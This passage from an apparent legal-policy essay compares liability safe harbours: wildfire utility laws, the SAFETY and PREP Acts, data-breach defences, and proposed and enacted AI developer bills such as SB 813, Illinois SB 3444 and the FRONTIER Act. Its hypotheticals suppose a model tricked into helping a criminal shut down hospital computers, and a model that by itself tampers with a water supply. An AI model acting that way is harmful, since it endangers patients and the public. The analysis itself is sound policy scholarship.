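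The first plans suggest that this is a real problem. Tucson Electric Power's plan has 26 pages and Arizona Public Service's has 69, and neither gives figures for planned spending, according to KNAU. PG&E's plan in California has 593 pages, and the 2023 to 2025 plan from PacifiCorp's subsidiary Rocky Mountain Power has 153. Tucson Electric's spokesman replied that utilities face different risks and that Arizona does not require them to list every internal procedure. Page counts are a crude measure, because long plans can be padded. The lack of dates and budgets is more worrying, because without a schedule nobody can later check whether a utility did its work on time.

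The forestry department could have demanded more, but it issued three pages of rules that mostly restated the law, and its director said the agency would learn from the plans it received. Under the Arizona law, a plan takes effect automatically if the forester does not ask for changes or more information within 120 days. An understaffed agency could therefore grant the protection without finishing its review.

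Both companies' plans reserve power shut-offs for rare, extreme conditions. The Oregon jury blamed PacifiCorp for failing to cut the power. Research by a federal laboratory, cited by KNAU, found that shut-offs are very effective at preventing fires, though they disrupt customers' lives and carry risks of their own. Under Arizona's law, a utility that leaves its lines live in a storm may have a defence because its approved plan made shut-offs a last resort.

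Arizona has also reversed the usual American approach, which gives more weight to breaking a safety rule than to obeying one. Following the plan normally settles the question in the utility's favour, and breaking it is not negligence per se. Claimants also cannot use one utility's plan as evidence against another, which makes it harder to compare a defendant with a more careful competitor, as Hand did in *The T.J. Hooper*.

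### What a family with a burnt house would receive

Suppose forecasters predict a windstorm and fire officials urge a utility to cut the power. The utility's approved plan reserves shut-offs for the most severe conditions, and its managers decide that this storm does not qualify. A line falls and starts a fire that burns down an uninsured house worth $800,000, but nobody is hurt. A jury would think the managers were careless, but not extremely careless.

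In Montana, the family could use the officials' warnings to overcome the presumption and recover the value of the house. In Wyoming and Arizona, it would receive nothing from the utility unless it showed that the managers had misapplied their own plan. In Utah, it would probably receive nothing if the plan dealt with falling lines and the utility had done all the planned work at that spot. In California, the family could claim the full $800,000 without proving carelessness.

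If the jury found the managers grossly negligent, as in Oregon, the Wyoming family would recover $800,000 but nothing for distress. The Arizona family would have to show recklessness, and lawyers would dispute whether gross negligence meets that standard.

An insured family would fare much better, because its insurer would pay for the house. McDermott concludes that the new laws reduce or eliminate insurers' subrogation claims against utilities, so the insurer and its policyholders would bear the loss. For people with little or no insurance, these laws provide no one else to pay in the utility's place.

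Utah limits claims even where the defence fails. The Utah Legislature's *Energy Independence Amendments* (2024) caps damages for pain and distress at $100,000, adjusted for inflation, for each person without physical injuries. If none of the 201 Oregon plaintiffs had been physically injured, Utah's original cap would have limited their damages for pain and distress to about $20 million in total. The cap applies even to a careless utility, unless it had no approved plan or the state commission finds that it materially departed from the plan in the area of the fire. Victims must request that finding within 180 days of the fire, when they may still be looking for housing and the investigation may still be under way.

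The same law lets a large utility build up a fire fund through a customer surcharge of up to $3.70 a month for an average household. The fund covers economic losses above the utility's insurance, after shareholders have paid the first $10 million in a year. It can help victims who win their claims, but not those whose claims the 2020 defence bars, because the utility owes them nothing.

The rules on repaying the fund oddly favour judgments over settlements. A challenger can ask the commission to make the utility repay money it spent on a settlement, but must prove that the spending was imprudent. The law treats any payment of a court judgment as prudent. So a utility that a jury finds careless can pay economic damages from its customers' money without repaying any of it, while a utility that settles the same claim might have to repay some. Repayment is capped at 10% of the equity value of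 the utility's distribution network in Utah. California's cap is proportionately higher, and its repayment rule does not favour judgments.

### Whether the wildfire shields buy any care

Supporters say these laws give the public better fire planning in exchange for protecting utilities from liability. In Wyoming, utilities' fire plans had been voluntary and had no state oversight. A supporter of the bill said in *New Law Aims To Protect Utility Companies And Ratepayers From Wildfire Lawsuits* (Cowboy State Daily, 2025) that firefighters and local people would now be able to comment on the plans. Public review is an improvement, but a state can have it without limiting utilities' liability. Washington, for example, requires utilities to file plans and offers them no such protection in return.

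The argument that these laws lead utilities to take better care is also weaker than in California wherever utilities already faced a negligence rule. Montana's legislators worried that courts might treat power lines as an ultrahazardous activity and impose strict liability, but a ban on strict liability alone would have addressed that concern. Laws that also excuse ordinary negligence can leave a utility, like the chemical company with the faulty seals, with little reason to take precautions outside its plan.

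The better argument for these laws, which also applied in California, is that customers pay more for power when investors fear the next fire. That is a good reason to limit a utility's losses, but it does not justify making the families whose houses burn bear the cost when a small charge on every bill could pay for it.

### Anti-terrorism products under the SAFETY Act

Congress passed the SAFETY Act in 2002, after the attacks of September 11, because it feared that liability would keep useful security products off the market. A company might earn $1 million from selling a bomb detector and face billions of dollars in claims if the detector missed a bomb. The Act lets sellers of equipment, software and services apply to the Department of Homeland Security for liability protection in advance.

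The department considers, among other things, whether the product works, how large the seller's potential liability is, and how likely the seller is to hold the product back without protection. The last factor is the subject of the fifth premise of the argument for safe harbours, and the Act requires officials to consider it for each product. Most of the wildfire laws rest on an assumption about it for a whole industry.

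A successful applicant receives a designation, which usually lasts five to eight years. The department decides how much liability insurance the seller must carry, but cannot require more than the seller can buy without unreasonably distorting the product's price. That amount is the most the seller can owe for an attack. Victims cannot recover punitive damages, and a court reduces their award by what they receive from their own insurance and similar sources. The department also interprets the Act as allowing claims only against the seller, which protects a stadium or airport that uses the product.

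The department can go further and certify the product if it finds that the product performs as intended, meets its specifications and is safe to use. Certification gives the seller a presumption that it qualifies for the government contractor defence, which normally protects companies that build equipment to the government's specifications. A claimant can overcome the presumption only by proving fraud or wilful misconduct in the information that the seller gave the department, so proving that the seller was careless is not enough.

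Suppose the department requires $50 million of insurance, and a faulty detector fails to stop an attack that causes $400 million of harm. If the seller has only a designation, the victims can recover at most $50 million in total, or 12.5 cents for each dollar lost. If the product is also certified and the defence succeeds, they receive nothing from the seller. The Act has no compensation fund, so they would depend on their own insurance, on any assets of the attackers, or on Congress to create a fund, as it did after the September 11 attacks.

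Linking the cap to insurance has a clear advantage over a simple immunity, because the money is in place before the attack and the insurer has a reason to check how well the product works. Certification removes much of that advantage, because an insurer that expects the defence to succeed has less to lose from a bad product.

No court appears to have decided a claim on the strength of the Act. The closest case followed a shooting in Las Vegas in October 2017, when a gunman in a hotel fired on a music festival, killing 58 people that night. The hotel's owner, MGM Resorts, had hired a security company with certified services for the festival. In 2018 MGM sued more than a thousand victims, asking courts to declare that the Act protected it from their claims. The Act's protection applies only if the department determines that an attack was an act of terrorism, which it had never done for the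 shooting. MGM later settled for up to $800 million, mostly paid by insurers, so no court decided whether the Act protected it. The main evidence of the Act's value to sellers is that they still apply for its protection after more than twenty years.

### Vaccines and treatments under the PREP Act

The PREP Act of 2005 gives much stronger protection. It applies when the US health secretary declares that a disease or other threat is, or could become, a public health emergency. The Act then gives immunity from almost all claims for losses caused by the countermeasures listed in the declaration, which can include vaccines, drugs, tests and protective equipment. This immunity covers the companies and people who make, distribute or administer them. The maker does not have to show that it was careful. Compliance matters mainly in deciding which products qualify, because a product generally needs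 approval or emergency authorisation from federal regulators.

The only exception is for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, so a company that carelessly contaminated a batch of vaccine would still be protected. The claimant has to sue in a federal court in Washington, DC, and meet a higher standard of proof than in an ordinary civil case. She must show that the defendant acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew it had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded an obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit. If federal drug regulators oversee the conduct, she generally cannot succeed unless the government has already taken enforcement action.

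Unlike the wildfire shields, the Act offers compensation in place of a lawsuit. The Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program pays medical costs that nobody else covers, lost income of up to $50,000 a year, and a death benefit to survivors. It does not cover pain and suffering or lawyers' fees. People usually have one year from receiving the product to file a claim, and they cannot ask a court to review the decision. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in December 2024 that people had filed more than 13,000 claims by June 2024. The programme had decided about a quarter of them and found fewer than 100 eligible. It had paid about $6.5 million, most of it for injuries from the 2009 swine flu vaccine.

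These figures do not prove that the programme turns away thousands of deserving people. Millions of people fall ill for unrelated reasons in the months after a vaccination, and a fair system would reject their claims. But many claims failed because people missed the deadline or did not supply medical records, which are reasons unrelated to the cause of the injury. The long backlog also hurts deserving claimants.

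The older federal programme for routine vaccines shows that a law can limit lawsuits and still compensate people more generously. It pays limited damages for pain, usually covers lawyers' fees, and allows appeals to the courts. A small tax on each dose funds it, and it has paid more than $5 billion since the late 1980s. The two programmes' totals are not directly comparable, because the older one covers many more doses over many more years. But Congress could have set different rules on deadlines, fees and appeals.

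The PREP Act satisfies the fifth premise better than most safe harbours. In an emergency, the government wants companies to produce hundreds of millions of doses quickly, and most of the benefit goes to people who never pay the company. A manufacturer could reasonably refuse to take part if it had to pay for every rare side effect. That justifies protecting the manufacturer, but it is an equally strong reason to compensate the few people injured while everyone else benefits.

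### Data breaches and recognised frameworks

The safe harbours for data breaches cover the most companies. Ohio passed the first in 2018. Its law gives companies an affirmative defence against tort claims that poor security caused a breach, if they had a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. One such framework is the Cybersecurity Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. The company must prove that it conformed, and the standard it must meet depends partly on its size, its resources and the sensitivity of its data. Utah and Iowa later passed similar defences, while Connecticut's law only protects compliant companies from punitive damages.

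Nobody has to approve an Ohio company's programme before a breach, so whether it conformed is examined only in the lawsuit. The frameworks also leave much to the company. The federal one describes results, such as controlling who has access to data, and lets each organisation decide how to achieve them. Two companies could both conform while one protected its customers much better than the other. A dispute over whether a programme "reasonably" conformed can therefore closely resemble a dispute over whether the company was negligent, which leaves the company with less certainty than it hoped for.

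When the defence succeeds, customers receive nothing for their tort claims. They may still have a contract claim, and banks usually refund fraudulent card payments. But someone who spends months clearing up a stolen identity bears most of that burden alone.

Florida's legislature passed a broader protection in 2024, but Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed it, saying it would protect companies that met only minimum standards and could leave people's data less secure. A second attempt, the Florida House of Representatives' *HB 1183* (2025), proposed a presumption against liability in class actions. The bill required a disaster recovery plan and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), and it put the burden of proving compliance on the company. It also let the company use an assessment by its own staff as proof.

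A later version of the bill would have applied to class actions filed before it became law. The breaches in those cases had already happened, so the bill could not have encouraged precautions against them and would only have moved losses from companies to their customers.

No published study appears to have measured whether any of these laws reduced breaches. A study could test their effect by following similar companies on either side of a state border and checking whether those eligible for the defence adopted more of the recommended controls. This would be better than comparing breach counts in Ohio and other states, because a company based in Ohio may serve customers across the country, and a company with better security may discover and report more of its breaches.

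The effect may well be small. Suppose a company has a 4% chance each year of a breach that would cost its customers $10 million. Most of them could not prove that a later fraud came from this breach rather than another, so the company expects to pay only $1 million in damages if one happens. Qualifying for the defence would therefore save it at most $40,000 a year in damages on average. If conforming to a framework costs $200,000 a year, the defence alone would not give the company enough reason to conform, although the precautions might be worth much more than that to its customers.

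## Safe harbours written for AI developers

Bills written for frontier developers could be worth far more to them than a data-breach defence is to most companies, because some cover disasters that cause billions of dollars of harm. To qualify for protection, a developer would have to get its models certified by a private body under some bills, or publish its own safety documents under others. As of early December 2026, none of the stronger versions appears to have become law, but California has enacted a very weak one.

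### Private regulators for AI

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Dean Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary certification system for AI developers. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and check whether developers follow them. If someone misused a certified developer's model to hurt another person, the victim could not sue the developer in tort unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private body could withdraw a developer's certificate, and the commission could withdraw the licence of a body that ignored violations.

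Suppose a criminal tricks a certified model into helping him shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital could sue the criminal, who probably cannot pay, but it could not recover damages from the developer by proving only ordinary carelessness. If the model shut down the computers by itself while doing a harmless task, ordinary tort law would apply.

This distinction fits the common view that a criminal is more to blame than whoever made his tools. But training a model to refuse to help criminals is one of a developer's most important precautions. Under Ball's plan, a developer that did this training carelessly would owe nothing as long as it kept its certificate and was not grossly negligent. The plan therefore depends on the private body checking that precaution well.

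### California's SB 813 as first proposed

SB 813 began as a bill on how long occupational therapists must keep client records, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the bill's versions. By March 2025 its author, state senator Jerry McNerney, had replaced that text with a scheme close to Ball's, in which the attorney general would license private certifiers for three years at a time. Each certifier would write its own plan for auditing models and handling dangers such as biological weapons. The attorney general could accept or reject the plan but not change it.

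Certification gave an affirmative defence against claims for personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. This was much broader than Ball's protection, because it covered accidents as well as misuse and protected even a grossly negligent developer. It also protected companies that used a certified model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but sends its cars out anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the developer.

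The defence applied if the model was certified when the injury occurred, which could have led to odd results. Suppose a developer carelessly releases an uncertified model in March and a criminal uses it in April to design a toxin. If the developer obtains a certificate in June and the toxin kills people in July, the developer would have a defence, even though the model was uncertified when it was released and misused. If the model had instead been certified in March and the certificate had lapsed in June, the developer would have no defence. California's wildfire rule avoids some of this problem because it depends on whether the utility was certified on the day its equipment started the fire.

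The committee also objected that the defence would discourage companies from looking for hazards. A company that found a danger and ignored it might be accused of causing harm intentionally, while one that never looked would be safe. Certifiers would compete for customers and so be tempted to lower their standards. Each certifier would audit its own independence from the industry and would face no penalty worse than losing its licence. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier.

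A group of academics and other experts who supported the bill argued that AI changes too quickly for government agencies to regulate in the usual way, and that independent experts could update standards sooner. They also wanted to give developers legal clarity. The speed of change is a good reason to have independent experts write standards, but it does not show that meeting those standards should end liability. The committee suggested that certification might attract developers even without legal protection, because customers and government buyers would trust a certified model more. If so, the defence gives developers more protection than is needed to attract them, but if the committee is wrong, few may join a voluntary scheme without it.

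Business groups objected to the bill even though it promised near-immunity. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that it left terms such as "heightened care" undefined, and the trade association TechNet that it excluded industry from writing the standards. Both may have valued the defence but doubted that their members could rely on it.

### From a defence to a sentence about evidence

In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. The change would have removed protection for companies using the model. Any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to the presumption could overcome it. Like Montana's presumption for utilities, it would rarely have changed the result of a negligence case. It was probably weaker than the presumption California gives a certified utility.

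A later version dropped the presumption and offered developers no other legal protection for being certified. It renamed the certifiers independent verification organizations (IVOs) and created a state commission to publish standards for them. One set would test whether a model met the legal minimum, and a stricter set would identify developers that went well beyond it. Failing to meet a standard would not by itself create liability.

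In July 2026, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) published amendments that McNerney had accepted after hearing from interested groups. One provided that an audit performed under the state's standards would be relevant to a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, but would not decide it. The final bill kept this provision as section 8898.4, but dropped the commission and the two sets of standards, and had the Government Operations Agency choose IVOs. The governor signed the bill in September 2026.

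Section 8898.4 lets a jury consider an audit, which it could usually have done anyway, so the section gives compliance the weakest effect a legislature can choose. This is close to what the Consumer Attorneys of California asked for in 2025. The section also keeps the earlier rule that failing to meet a standard does not create liability by itself. Breaking an AI standard identified under this law is therefore not negligence per se, and following it is not a defence, so in both cases the standard has less legal effect than most safety statutes.

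The section refers to "the fact that an audit has been performed", not to its result. An audit can show that a developer paid for an outside check, but a court will still need to know what the auditor examined and found. Victims can also use the findings. Suppose an auditor reports that a model sometimes gives useful help with making a pathogen and recommends a $2 million filter. The developer delays, and someone uses the model in an attack. The report would be strong evidence that the developer knew of the danger and of a cheap way to reduce it.

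The scheme is voluntary, so a developer worried about such a report can choose not to commission one. Its lawyers might recommend this, since the law gives little in return. A court could still find that a careful developer would have had its model audited, but this would be more likely if audits were already common, and a voluntary law may not make them so.

The law does address one of the Senate committee's worries. An IVO can charge the developer it assesses, but the fee cannot depend on the result. This rules out the crudest conflict of interest, although an IVO that wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient. The law takes effect on 1 January, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, but the agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will choose IVOs. It will be some time before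 anyone knows whether courts give these audits much weight.

Legislators in other states have considered similar ideas, including in Ohio's HB 628 and Virginia's HB 797. TechNet told the Assembly committee that separate state schemes might require technically incompatible practices. This objection is fair when states write different standards, but it applies less to a rule like section 8898.4, which lets developers choose whether to take part.

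### Publishing a safety protocol in Illinois

Illinois SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would have given developers of frontier models immunity for the worst disasters if they published safety documents and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. They would not have needed a certificate. The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, or with computing that cost more than $100 million.

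The immunity covers only a "critical harm", which means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must also come about in one of two ways:

- someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and the model causes or materially enables the harm;
- the model acts with no meaningful human intervention, and its conduct would be a crime if a person had done it.

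The immunity would usually not cover a cyberattack that a person directs with a model's help, because such an attack fits neither description, but it could cover an attack that the model carries out alone.

The thresholds make a developer better off after a larger disaster. Suppose a model acting alone tampers with a city's water supply, the developer was careless but not reckless, and a court would award $3 million to each person seriously injured. The developer owes $297 million if 99 people are seriously injured, but nothing if 100 are. Victims' lawyers would therefore argue that fewer people were seriously injured, while the developer would argue that more were.

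A cap on liability would address the worry that no developer can plan for unlimited losses, which is one possible argument for the thresholds. Unlike the thresholds, a cap would not leave victims of the largest disasters worse off than victims of smaller ones. If Illinois had capped liability at $1 billion, the developer in this example would still owe $300 million to the 100 victims.

To qualify, a developer would have to publish a safety and security protocol and follow it until the model's release. The protocol must summarise:

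- how the developer tests for critical harms and what level of risk would lead it to act;
- which precautions it takes and how it judges whether they work;
- whether and how it uses outside assessors;
- how it protects unreleased models from theft or tampering;
- how it will watch for harm after release;
- how it decides that a new model needs further assessment.

When it releases the model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises the test results and what it did about the risks it found. It can redact both documents to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information.

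These requirements mostly make a developer describe its own standard, without setting how demanding that standard must be. A protocol could meet the requirement on outside assessors by stating that the developer uses none. As in Arizona, a developer could more easily prove that it had followed a short, vague protocol. No official has to approve the protocol, so there is even less assurance than under Arizona's law that anyone has considered what the protocol leaves out.

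The bill also requires the developer to follow the protocol only until release. Suppose the developer promises in its protocol that staff will investigate signs of misuse within a day, but after release it cuts the team and ignores reports for a month. It could still be immune unless its neglect amounted to recklessness. This is a serious gap for AI, because a developer that keeps a model on its own servers can often learn about new dangers from how people use the model, and then change or withdraw it.

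A developer would not have to publish the two documents for a new model if it could not reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially in capability or risk from one it had already evaluated. This would save work on minor updates. It would also make immunity depend on the developer's own forecast, which a court could later find unreasonable.

The exception for recklessness would leave victims with a claim in the clearest cases. A developer might well be reckless if it saw in testing that its model gave good instructions for making a nerve agent, and released the model anyway. If it never ran that test, it would more easily be seen as merely careless, and victims would have to prove that skipping such an obvious test was itself reckless.

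### Other ways to qualify in Illinois

SB 3444 offered two alternatives to developers that had already produced a broadly similar protocol. One was to agree to be bound by the safety and security requirements under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which provides for codes of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already signed the EU's code in 2025, so this option would probably have required very little extra of them.

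The other option was an agreement with a federal agency. The agreement had to give the agency access to the developer's models for research and evaluation, and let it publish information about its evaluations of released models. But the bill did not require the model to do well in the evaluations. A developer could give the agency access, receive a worrying evaluation, release the model and still qualify, although ignoring the evaluation might be evidence of recklessness.

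A developer taking the federal route would have to file a certification with the state attorney general. The bill makes a materially false statement in that certification a violation but sets no specific penalty. A developer would also comply if it followed another state's substantially similar safety framework. Large developers already had to publish such a framework in California, so they might have received immunity in Illinois for obeying California law. That makes the bill hard to defend on the fifth premise, which requires the protection to change what companies do.

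### OpenAI's support and the end of the bill

OpenAI supported SB 3444 in spring 2026. Its representative argued that states should help create a consistent national system and avoid conflicting rules that add work but do little to improve safety, according to PPC Land (2026). The company also said the bill focused on reducing serious harm from the most advanced systems while letting people and businesses in Illinois use the technology. These are reasonable arguments for common safety rules, but a state can adopt the same rules as California without making developers immune.

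Anthropic opposed the bill, and PPC Land lists it among the critics who argued that removing liability would give developers less reason to prevent these disasters. Law professor Gabriel Weil told Fortune (2026) that developers would get near-total protection in return for "a very weak requirement". An advocacy group said that 90% of people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The question apparently did not mention the publication requirements, so the poll is better evidence that voters dislike immunity than that they reject granting it in exchange for meeting those requirements.

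The bill's sponsor, state senator Bill Cunningham, said in April that the final version was highly unlikely to include sweeping relief for developers. No final version had emerged when the bill went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May, after a series of extended deadlines, according to the Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026). This was still the last recorded action in mid-July (BillTrack50, 2026). The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the legislature's term ends in January 2027.

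### Professional mistakes under the RISE Act

The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, covers much more ordinary harms. It would protect AI developers from liability when licensed professionals, such as doctors, lawyers, engineers and financial advisers, use their products to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a description of the model, including its limits, and the main instructions that govern its behaviour. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation, and update all of this within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new kind of failure. The Act would not protect reckless or wilful misconduct.

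Suppose a doctor relies on an AI system that misses a tumour. If the documentation warned that the system often missed such tumours, the patient could sue the doctor for relying on it, and the doctor would usually have malpractice insurance. Because someone insured often remains liable, the fourth premise is easier to satisfy than in Illinois. But if the doctor used the system carefully, the patient might recover nothing from either the doctor or the developer.

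The RISE Act would give developers a useful incentive to disclose failures, because a developer could lose its protection by leaving a known failure undisclosed for more than 30 days. But the Act would protect developers only where a trained person stands between the model and the victim, not when a terrorist used a model to make a weapon or when a model acted alone. Congress had not passed the bill by December 2026.

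### Duties without protection

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 took the opposite approach. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage from certain attacks. An outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance annually (Fortune, 2024). The attorney general could have sued violators, and victims would have kept their ordinary tort claims.

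SB 1047 would have made the quality of a developer's safety protocol, and how faithfully the developer had followed it, "relevant but not conclusive" to whether the developer had taken reasonable care. SB 813 later used almost the same words about audits. Under SB 1047, a court would also have compared the protocol with those of similar developers. The court in *The T.J. Hooper* treated industry practice in much the same way, as relevant to reasonable care but not conclusive.

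The governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His main objection, quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, was that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how risky their uses were. The committee later described SB 1047 as setting a minimum for safety and the first version of SB 813 as setting a maximum, because a certified developer would have had no legal reason to do more.

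In 2025 California enacted a narrower law, SB 53. It requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The legislature removed an earlier version's requirement for annual outside audits. Anthropic wrote in its endorsement that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. This suggests that compliance cost little, but the law still prevents a developer from quietly dropping those practices when competition increases.

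Illinois restored the audit requirement in SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The law applies to developers of large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires an outside audit every year from 2028. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material departures and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer publishes a summary, and state officials can read the full report.

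Neither SB 53 nor SB 315 lets victims sue over a violation. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that only the state attorney general can enforce these laws, as with New York's similar law. This does not make developers immune, because a person harmed by a model can still bring an ordinary negligence claim, and the developer's published framework may help show what it knew and promised to do.

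Those ordinary claims matter because the fines are small. The maximum penalty under SB 315 is $3 million per violation, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. For the smallest company covered, that is 0.6% of annual revenue. If delaying a major release by a month would cost a developer $100 million, a single fine would not persuade it to wait. The risk of owing victims billions might persuade it, provided they could trace the harm to the developer and prove their case.

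OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, which passed the Illinois House by 110 votes to none. Their support is some evidence against the idea that developers will accept outside audits only in exchange for protection from liability. It does not show that they would volunteer for audits, because a company may support a requirement that also binds its competitors. But a legislature that can simply require audits has less reason to obtain them by limiting victims' claims.

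The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would help victims more than any of these laws. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let people sue developers over unsafe designs and inadequate warnings. It would also bar developers from waiving users' rights through their terms of service. Like the RISE Act, it had not become law by December 2026. The two bills take opposite approaches to developers' liability for their models' mistakes, although the RISE Act covers far fewer cases.

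### What the federal drafts protect

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026 and introduced a revised part of it on 23 July as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would require large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and have an outside auditor check their compliance every year. Federally licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) would also assess the largest developers, defined as those that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

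The bill's liability shield would give IVOs broad immunity over harms from the models they assess, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by their wilful misconduct, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026). The June draft also shielded IVOs. The usual argument is that a small auditing firm could never pay for a catastrophe and might refuse the work. But an immune auditor has less reason to be careful, and victims could not recover damages from one that carelessly approved a dangerous model.

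The bill would partly replace that incentive with the threat of losing a licence. The government must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified fail to reach an acceptable level of safety. The IVO can keep its licence if it shows that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This rule sensibly rewards IVOs for reporting problems, but it will work best where the government can discover failures before they cause a disaster.

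The FRONTIER Act's standard would be a poor basis for a safe harbour if Congress later wanted to add one. The bill requires a developer to reduce catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Suppose a model brings benefits of $50 billion a year and causes average catastrophic losses of $1 billion a year, and a $10 million filter would halve those losses. Judge Hand's formula clearly requires the filter, because it costs less than the $500 million of harm it would prevent, but the bill's definition does not seem to, because the model's benefits already exceed the risk. If meeting that standard ended liability, a developer with a very useful model could ignore cheap precautions.

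Developers might still gain protection indirectly, through the bill's limits on state law. As introduced, section 9 bars states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in areas such as risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. Courts sometimes read such limits as covering tort claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a federal ban on additional state "requirements" stopped a patient from suing over an approved medical device. Section 9 differs from that ban because it refers to "new" obligations, and negligence is an old one. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes the limit as matching the regulatory functions the bill takes over. Congress could avoid the dispute by expressly preserving negligence claims.

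The limit may not survive in that form. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version that would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one, but she had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The last action listed in the September copy of LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) was the referral to committees on 23 July. There was still no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will then control both chambers but have not decided how to handle AI.

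Anthropic published its own proposal for federal rules in June 2026. It would require developers to give independent evaluators access to their most capable models and to unredacted risk reports. The evaluators would publish their view of each report, including any disagreement about the level of risk. The passages on evaluation quoted by the Assembly committee offer developers no protection in return for complying.

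Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the approach to aircraft regulation and argued that the government should be able to block a model that fails. Aircraft makers can generally still be sued for product liability after regulators certify their designs, so the comparison does not support a safe harbour.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Condition | Effect | Harms covered | Exceptions | Status in December 2026 |
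|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's plan | Certificate from a licensed private body | Immunity from tort claims | Misuse by others | Recklessness, deceit, gross negligence | Proposal |
| SB 813, March 2025 | Certified model | Affirmative defence | Personal injury and property damage | Intentional misconduct | Replaced |
| SB 813, as amended after April 2025 | Certified model | Weak presumption of care, for developers only | Personal injury and property damage | Any contrary evidence the court accepts | Dropped |
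| SB 813, as enacted | Audit under an identified standard | Relevant evidence | Any harm from AI | None needed | Law, in effect from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Published protocol and report, or an alternative route | Immunity | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, from listed causes | Intentional or reckless conduct | Stalled in committee when last recorded |
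| RISE Act | Published model information and documentation for professionals | Immunity | Errors in professional services | Reckless or wilful misconduct | Not passed |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal licence for an IVO | Immunity for the IVO, not the developer | Harms from models it assesses | Wilful misconduct causing death or serious injury | Not passed, under revision |
| SB 53 and Illinois SB 315 | None, since the duties are compulsory | No protection | Catastrophic risks | None needed | Law, with Illinois audits from 2028 |
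| SB 1047 | None, since the duties were compulsory | No protection | Critical harms | None needed | Vetoed in 2024 |
| AI LEAD Act | None | New claims for victims | Harm from defective AI products | None needed | Not passed |

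## Attribution: can a catastrophe be traced to a developer's model?

A developer has a reason to seek a safe harbour only if it expects to pay for disasters outside it. Under the third premise, victims must therefore be able to prove what caused their losses, and American courts require them to prove two kinds of cause. Conduct is a factual cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. It is a legal cause if it is also close enough to the harm to justify liability. Suppose the careless farmer's haystack sets fire to his neighbour's cottages, and a fire engine on its way there hits a cyclist two miles away. The cyclist would have been unhurt without the fire, but a court might well find the haystack too remote a cause to hold the farmer liable.

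### How investigators trace a fire

When a power line starts a wildfire, factual cause mostly depends on where the fire began. Investigators work back from burn marks and witness accounts to a small area, then look for anything that could have lit it. Four things make this possible:

- a location, because a fire spreads outwards from one spot and investigators can rule out equipment elsewhere;
- physical remains, such as a broken cable, melted metal or a fallen tree;
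- time-stamped faults, because devices on the line record the moment of a short circuit, which investigators can compare with the first sighting of smoke;
- a public investigator, who can collect the equipment and publish a finding without needing the utility's agreement.

Investigators could connect even the Eaton fire to one idle power line, but their method is less reliable when several fires merge, as in Oregon.

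An AI model leaves investigators much less evidence. The same model runs in thousands of places at once, and its advice looks the same whether it came from one company's servers or from a copy on a laptop. The developer usually has the time-stamped records and often knows more about what happened than any public agency.

### A criminal who had a model's help

Suppose a man builds a weapon with advice from an AI model and kills 200 people. To recover damages from the developer, the victims' families have to prove that he used its model, that the model gave him help a careful developer would have blocked, that he would have failed without that help, and that his crime does not relieve the developer of liability.

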